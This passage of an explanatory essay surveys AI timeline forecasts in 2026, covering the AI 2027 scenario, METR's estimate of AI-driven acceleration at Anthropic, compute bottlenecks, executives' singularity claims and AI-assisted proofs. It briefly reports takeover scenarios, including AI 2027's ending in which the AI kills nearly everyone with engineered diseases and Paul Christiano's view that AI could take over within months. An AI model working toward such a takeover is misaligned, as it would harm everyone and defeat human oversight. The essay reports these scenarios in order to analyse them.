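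Becker also doubts that computers are powerful enough to simulate a brain. He cites a 2008 study, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggesting that this could take ten million times as much computing as Kurzweil's highest estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. At 2025 prices, hardware that fast would cost about $56 million, which a large company can easily afford. If current trends continue, hardware ten million times faster would still cost about $250 billion in 2045. So computing power is an obstacle only if the simulation has to include a great deal of chemistry, and nobody knows whether it does.

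The biologist Michael Hendricks, whom Becker interviewed, adds that an emulation would need a simulated body and surroundings, and that early failures might suffer terribly. The body is the easier part, since video games already have crude ones, though a poorly matched body might make the copy feel permanently ill. If Koch's theory is right, a simulation feels nothing and so cannot suffer. But nobody knows whether it is right, so the risk of suffering is a strong reason to go slowly, and anyone who took that risk seriously would expect uploading to arrive later than the technology allows.

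### If machine intelligence comes first

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help people engineer the connection between brains and computers. AI already does much of the work in this field. Replacing an older type of neural network with the type used in language models helped Card and colleagues decode more than 99 per cent of words correctly in tests. Brain maps would be impossible without automatic tracing. A superintelligence could probably trace a mouse brain without human correction and design far better electronics.

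AI could not collect ten years of safety data in one year. If AI that outdoes the best human researchers arrives in 2027, needs five years to invent a working device, and then needs three years of tests in animals and seven in people, healthy customers could have the device in 2042, after the 2030s but before 2045. This schedule assumes that AI achieves in five years what the trend in electrodes would not deliver until the next century. Simulated trials could shorten it if regulators and patients trusted them. Uploading avoids most of the safety problem because the preserved brain is already dead, so AI might speed up work on uploading more than work on nanobots.

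By then, though, people would have been using superhuman AI without implants for 15 years. They could ask it for a proof, a diagnosis or a business plan and read the answer in minutes. A direct connection would save some of that time but would not improve the answer. A brain that made up a millionth of a combined mind might add almost nothing to its thinking, like a human partner working with a strong chess program.

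Musk has long argued that people need brain-computer interfaces to keep up with AI, and Koch made a similar case in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017. Kurzweil thinks the interfaces would make AI an extension of ourselves instead of a competitor. But a faster link does not determine whether the person or the AI is in charge. If the person's goals guide the combined system, the person could also have directed the AI with a keyboard. Otherwise, signals sent back into the cortex would give the AI more influence over the person.

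Some people would still want to merge with machines for the experience, to understand ideas that no human brain can hold, or to avoid dying. Paralysed and blind people will want better implants whatever happens to AI. These are good reasons to expect the technology to keep improving, but only competition with AI makes it urgent for healthy people. If AI has already won that competition, they have less reason to accept the risk of getting implants early.

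## The November 2026 forecast of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project expects machines to overtake the best human AI researchers long before healthy people can buy a brain implant. Its forecast concerns the step Good's argument depends on, when machines take over the design of better machines. In April 2025, the group's head, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company that automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Their update of 10 November 2026 is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

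### From automated coding to superintelligence

In the scenario, AI passes four milestones in nine months. The last column shows how much faster AI software progresses than it would if human researchers worked without AI's help.

| Milestone in *AI 2027* | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Program as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
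| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all of AI research as well as the best people | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research far better than anyone | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Do every intellectual task far better than anyone | December 2027 | 2,000 |

At a speed-up of 25, a company makes about two years of ordinary progress every month. The AI Futures Project dated the later stages by estimating how long people alone would need to get from each stage to the next, then dividing by the speed-up. If people would need twenty years and AI makes the work go a hundred times faster, the stage takes about ten weeks. The twenty-year figure is mostly guesswork, because people have never built anything of the kind.

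The group has since redefined some of its milestones. Its "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers. Its superhuman AI researcher arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Another milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues say it could automate all white-collar work.

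### The trend in task length

To estimate when the first milestone would be reached, the AI Futures Project extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizons. In March 2025 METR reported that the best AI model could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, with a 50 per cent success rate. This time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. In many of its simulations, the project assumed that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before.

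That assumption matters a great deal. In the table, the starting horizon is one hour, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and a year has 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon reached | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | After 33 months | After 24 months |
| Ten working years | After 64 months | After 35 months |
| Infinite | Never | After 45 months |

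The last column follows von Foerster's kind of curve, which reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling. The physicist titotal criticized the model in June 2025 because its shrinking doublings produce a date within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. In titotal's view, the forecasters had also given little reason for choosing this curve, and it fitted the past data poorly.

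The AI Futures Project argued for faster-than-exponential growth on the grounds that an AI able to do tasks of any length at least as well as a person would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon has to reach infinity on some date, and exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time. This is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10 per cent per doubling is the right amount.

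Horizons have grown quickly since then. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent pace at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It projected that models would reach horizons of about six months in early 2028, which would probably make research inside AI companies about twice as fast. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that research speed doubled more than a year earlier than that, so the forecast was wrong about either the horizons or how they relate to research speed.

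One difficulty is that AI has no single time horizon. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, horizons are around 20 times longer on programming tasks that a computer can easily check than on METR's own tasks, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. The same models' horizons therefore differ by a factor of 40 to 60 between these two kinds of work, and AI research includes both. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

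In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues switched their preferred measure to coding speed-up. They estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double, subtracting one because a speed-up of one means AI gives no help. If AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings bring the speed-up to 2, 3 and 5.

### Robots, factories and biology in the scenario

The part of *AI 2027* set after superintelligence arrives relies on assumptions about the physical world. Governments set up special economic zones without the usual permits, and companies convert car factories and within about a year make roughly a million robots a month. In the happier of two endings, cures for many diseases follow by the end of the decade. In the other, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, places the start of space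 colonization at the very end of the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

A comparison with car production makes the robot figure more plausible. At 70 kilograms each, twelve million robots a year would weigh under a million tonnes, while the world's carmakers produce well over 100 million tonnes of vehicles. The speed is harder to believe. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached a bomber an hour in 1944, under urgent wartime pressure from the government. The scenario requires a similar conversion in about a third of the time, for a product with precision joints that few factories now make. Its medical assumptions also require much faster clinical trials.

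Someone can reject all of this and still accept the forecast for AI research, because automating that research requires only computers, electricity and people willing to let AI systems do it.

### How the dates moved

The authors never all expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. While they were writing, Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date by which he gave it a 50% chance of happening, moved from 2027 to 2028. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about four in five possible futures.

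| Forecast made | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion by 2028, as likely as not |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo: automated coder by late 2029, as likely as not |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: automated coder by mid-2028, as likely as not |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35 to 65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

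The rows refer to different milestones, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they do show the date moving later and then earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says the group had said beforehand that this might happen. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029.

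A critic at Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65 per cent came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, the help that AI gave to programmers was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken its prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for useful work, but it measures usefulness to everyone, and the critic had asked about usefulness to AI researchers. METR's evidence in November addressed that question much more directly.

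### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

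The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. A chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the company's models gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. For well-specified tasks as a whole, METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

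The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. That could mean the index had underrated Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate the change, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The estimate also depends on several recent models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 before METR added them. Someone who looks only at public models could still see one sudden jump followed by progress at the old pace.

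METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for "perhaps" 80 per cent of the extra pace, although other causes probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but researchers reported "signs of life".

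Most of the reasons for these judgements are secret. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore assess the benchmark trend for themselves, but must otherwise rely on people who saw more of the evidence. METR's account deserves considerable trust, since METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and published the result that weakens its own estimate.

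### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the increase plausibly come from AI automating that research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

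In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version but called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

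In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet its threshold for doubled progress. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, because either observation or expectation is enough. But a reader who hears only that Anthropic has met the threshold will probably assume that the company measured the doubling.

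### OpenAI's tasks and Claude's share of the work

Researchers at OpenAI hand tasks to AI agents, and the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how many the agents finish without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This comparison may overstate their improvement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, and researchers may have learned what to delegate. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves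 models to users.

By October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team. The trade was only hypothetical, but the answer suggests that they found the agents useful.

Another widely repeated figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that the share of development steps mostly handled by Claude, the company's AI model, rose from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent. The Rundown AI gives the exact numbers: Claude led under 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Each task counts in proportion to the time it would take a person. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from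 a broad prompt while a person supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude.

So the figure doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of Anthropic's research on its own. The rise is still too large for a moderate bias in the ratings to explain, unless that bias grew between February and August.

### From a faster pace to a date in 2027

If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use this figure, which puts actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of using this figure and related data to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

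| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research help that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their older model that reach a 1.7-fold pace in November 2026 | February 2027 |

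The last method gives a later date if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. A simpler model by Tom Davidson of Forethought also implies 2027, if software improvements can lead to further software improvements.

The methods agree quite well, but this is weaker support than it looks because they draw largely on the same few sources, mostly one company's internal data. An error there would affect several rows at once. The forecast also depends on the shape of the growth curve, which two measurements are not enough to determine. If the share of the work that Claude leads rises in a straight line from 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, it reaches 100 per cent in early 2028. If instead the ratio of work Claude leads to work it doesn't keeps multiplying at the same rate, as on an S-curve, the share passes 90 per cent by February 2027.

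The AI Futures Project could not determine why its August model had been so wrong. Its large revision is reasonable if METR is right, since forecasters should change their minds when something they thought very unlikely happens. But a model that gave the current situation so little chance of occurring is not a very reliable basis for forecasting next year, even after the project has adjusted it to match.

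### Programming time and computing power

Jones and Tonetti's weak links also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours for everything else and 4 hours for coding. The speed-up is 100/64, or about 1.6. In general, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

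1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Even instant coding would make the work only about 1.7 times faster overall (100/60). AI would have to speed up 80 per cent of the work tenfold, instead of 40 per cent, to reach an overall speedup of 3.6.

The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mixture of work, but when code takes less effort to write, they try ideas they would once have skipped. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If extra code can partly make up for other work, and coding has a weight of 0.4, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models and found that output per researcher more than doubled in all of them, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

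Computing power is the more serious bottleneck, because researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't give them more chips. If half of overall progress comes from more computing and half from better software, doubling the overall pace through software alone requires software to improve three times as fast. Cotra gives a range of two to three times. She reasons that if labour and computing contribute equally to finding software improvements, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she guesses that researchers at Anthropic must now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff there informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

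Her calculation assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments. The next table gives the speed of software progress with a fixed amount of computing, under that assumption and two less favourable ones.

| Research labour | Partly replaces computing | Replaces it with difficulty | Cannot replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
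| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

The middle case uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where zero means that labour cannot replace computing at all and 1 gives Cotra's version. At 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would never make research more than twice as fast, so an intelligence explosion in software would stop almost as soon as it began.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity using data on staff and computing at four AI companies. One estimate was about 2.6, which would make replacement easy. Another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, was roughly zero. The companies had expanded their staff and computing together, so the data could not separate the effects of the two very well.

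METR's result is new evidence on this question. If AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, software is improving about 2.4 times as fast, which is already above the ceiling in the middle column. If the factor is closer to 1.3, the low end of METR's range, software is improving only about 1.5 times as fast, and the ceiling could still be just above that. Mowshowitz reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

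The AI Futures Project also replies that better researchers get more out of each experiment because they choose more informative tests, run them at a smaller scale and abandon failures earlier. This is surely true up to a point, but how much AI would gain this way depends on whether it has good judgement about research.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

Researchers call this judgement "taste". In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton tested it with a benchmark called TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

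A model guessing at random on 92 pairs will often score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, so the rerun doesn't prove that newer models have worse taste, but it does suggest that taste hasn't improved along with coding. This casts some doubt on the February 2027 date, because the typical run behind it assumes that AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026.

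A forecaster can reply that safety proposals are an unusually hard case, because experts disagree about them and nobody can quickly find out who was right. Someone trying to make a model train more efficiently can run the experiment and measure the result, so an AI with mediocre taste might still do well by making many attempts. This reply is weaker when each attempt uses scarce computing power.

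OpenAI's researchers gave mixed reports about its AI agents in interviews for the company's November study. They criticized the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

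### Companies reporting on themselves

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in what it shows. Appearing to improve quickly helps an AI company attract investors, but appearing to stay below a threshold benefits a company whose safety policy imposes duties at that threshold. Companies could therefore overstate or understate their progress. In August, Anthropic's public wording was more modest than its private estimate.

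Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) complained that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were badly framed and its answers too coarse, and that the company had counted a missing response as a negative one. People can also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. The tools are far better now, but that doesn't make people better at timing themselves. The twelvefold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff therefore deserves little weight on its own.

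OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September, warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with the company's own measures, such as code written and experiments run. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to reach a more demanding milestone before then.

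### Patel, Erdil and the surveys

METR's report came out while several people were revising their forecasts. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants companies to pause.

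Broader surveys give much later dates, but they are older. In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. For automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that can do all tasks can presumably do all jobs, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

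The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts in 2025 and asked them about the state of AI in 2030. The experts gave about a 23 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human programmer. These answers are more useful than the older survey's, but they predate METR's report and most of the year's other evidence.

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, has seen the new evidence and still expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He has argued for years that research depends on computing power and real-world experience as well as ideas, and that AI still lacks abilities that short tasks with clear answers don't test. The weak results on TASTE and the gap between easily checked tasks and ordinary company work fit this view.

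Yet Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance of a similar milestone before 2028.

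## The claim that the singularity began in 2026

Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree about when an intelligence explosion might happen, but both place it in the future. Several technology company leaders said in 2026 that the singularity had already begun. Jack Clark of Anthropic made the fullest case on 17 October, in a lecture to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok.

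### Clark's definition, evidence and forecast

Clark described the singularity as a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge's 1993 essay in support, but in the quoted sentence Vinge attributes faster progress to "greater-than-human intelligence", which Clark's definition does not require.

Clark began with the problem, measured by Bloom and colleagues, that ideas seem to get harder to find. He argued that AI could reverse this by doing some of the research itself. Anthropic's researchers write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. In mathematics, AI has contributed key ideas to solving famous problems. Biologists have used it to design viruses and drug candidates, and it can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely. Clark stressed that the same technology does all of this, so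 an improvement to one model can help many fields at once.

He also cited two benchmarks. Mossalgue (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says the singularity is underway*, reports that since 2025 the top score has risen from 8 to 67.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and from 2 to 94 per cent on FrontierMath. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) adds that the 67.7 per cent came from a model using tools, and the 94 per cent is for a revised FrontierMath that excludes a separate tier of 43 problems. The earlier and later scores are therefore not fully comparable, but changes in the tests are unlikely to explain most of such large gains.

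Clark's forecast came from Anthropic's economists, who modelled American GDP in 2030 at 2025 prices. The GDP figures below are from 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 | Average growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2.3% |
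| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 3.6% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 7.9% |

Clark highlighted the extreme scenario but admitted it sounded "very outlandish", according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). In that scenario, annual growth reaches 15.4 per cent by about 2030. The American economy has grown faster than that only during the Second World War, when military orders put idle factories and unemployed people to work. Few people are unemployed today, so AI and robots would have to do most of the extra work.

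The other two scenarios are much less dramatic. The American economy grew by more than 4 per cent a year in the late 1990s, so even the "substantial" case would look like an ordinary boom. Anthropic's model could therefore prove right without growth that economists would call a singularity. The extreme scenario is easier to test, because a year or two of ordinary growth would make it almost impossible. It requires a $30 trillion economy to grow by an average of roughly 10 per cent a year for four years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026).

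### Altman, Musk, the Collisons and Hassabis

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a similar claim more than a year earlier in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, but that the change would be gradual because people would get used to each new ability. In July 2026 he told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The second statement is blunter, but anything past an event horizon is already inside the black hole, so Altman's position changed less than the headlines suggest.

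A gradual singularity is also hard to disprove. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that, on Altman's view, people could treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

Kahn (2026) collected several other statements in the Fortune article *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity" and repeated the claim in July. In August Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to their investors that the world had entered it on 1 January, although they also called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

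Hassabis made the weakest claim. In a discussion with Amodei, he gave a 50 per cent chance of AI with human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI*. On that estimate, even human-level AI, the step before superintelligence, may be years away.

Stripe has some data to support its founders' claim. It told Kahn that the number of companies incorporating through its Atlas service had more than doubled, and that the median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms had risen by 20 per cent since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed fairly flat. This is good evidence that AI helps people run a business alone. But one-person firms produce a small part of national output, and a 20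 per cent rise in their number falls far short of an irreversible change in human life.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

The mathematical results of 2026 are much stronger evidence. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

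The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers. Apart from some well-understood cases, the function equals zero only at points on a single line. This limits how far the standard estimate of the number of primes can be from the true count. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the theorem implies that the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million.

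Alpöge guided the search. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first worked in a simpler mathematical setting, then switched to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a key suggestion for the later part of the proof. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, and that the next day the Lean community announced its "full confidence" in the result.

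Few people expected this so soon. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Each of the seven problems carries a $1 million award.

A machine did more of the work in a result from early November, when the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing. Roughly, the theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), people built the research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof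 on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis and wrote *The Singularity Is Far*, reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Clark called the result "an evocative taste of the singularity", a more cautious claim than his lecture's statement that the singularity is here.

In October OpenAI published 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them.

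These results show that AI can produce long, correct and original arguments on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, since there were no existing answers to copy. The results are weaker evidence that AI can reason in ways no human could. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shared his work with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. If that draft is correct, a single person was able to solve the problem in the same year. A list of solved problems also leaves out how many others the systems tried and failed to solve.

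Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove it. But Bostrom used the example to show how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, not to predict that any machine able to prove the hypothesis would be close to such power.

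### From proofs to laboratories

Mathematics is an unusually good subject for AI because checking a proof is easy and conclusive, so a system can try thousands of arguments and keep the one that passes. Hassabis expects slower progress in the natural sciences, where results are harder to verify and often require experiments. Williams thinks the intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

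Theoretical physics is an intermediate case. Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished problems, and EconoTimes reports that it answered 49 correctly at an average cost of less than $3 each. In several cases where the models' answers differed from the official one, the experts rechecked the official answer and changed it. The score could be slightly too high if nobody checked the matching answers as carefully. The researchers cautioned in October that success on assigned problems had not yet led to AI agents making new advances in theoretical physics.

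In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. That success rate is excellent when each test is a quick experiment on bacteria, but it would be far too low for medicines, because each test in people takes years and failures can kill.

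Clark expects the world's ten million scientists to direct "a billion virtual scientists", or a hundred each. He also urged governments to build laboratories and robots before there is a shortage, so he accepts that thinking will not be the only limit on research. If a hundred virtual biologists share one laboratory, they will spend most of their time waiting to use it.

The proofs have no direct bearing on whether engineers can build a nanofactory, whether a drug can slow ageing or whether a healthy person can safely live with a brain implant. They could help indirectly by speeding up AI research. Williams points out that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making AI models more capable. Some improvements to training are mathematical, but researchers still have to test them on scarce computer chips.

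### The older definitions in December 2026

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so one important exception disqualifies a system. The TASTE results suggest that choosing between research proposals is such an exception. Good also expected human-machine partnerships to do the best work only until an ultraintelligent machine existed, so Alpöge's work with Claude belongs to the period before the intelligence explosion. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that the feedback Good described has begun, although people still do much of the essential work.

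Vinge's singularity required minds greater than ours, which Clark still placed in the future in May. He said in Oxford that AI would "soon be more capable than all of us collectively", according to NDTV. Vinge's other sign was that our models of the future would stop working. Progress in mathematics and AI research has come sooner this year than forecasters expected, but they knew what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look like and got only the date wrong. Clark's lecture also fits poorly with this criterion, because he quoted Vinge's line that "our models must be discarded" and then used an economic model to forecast GDP four years ahead.

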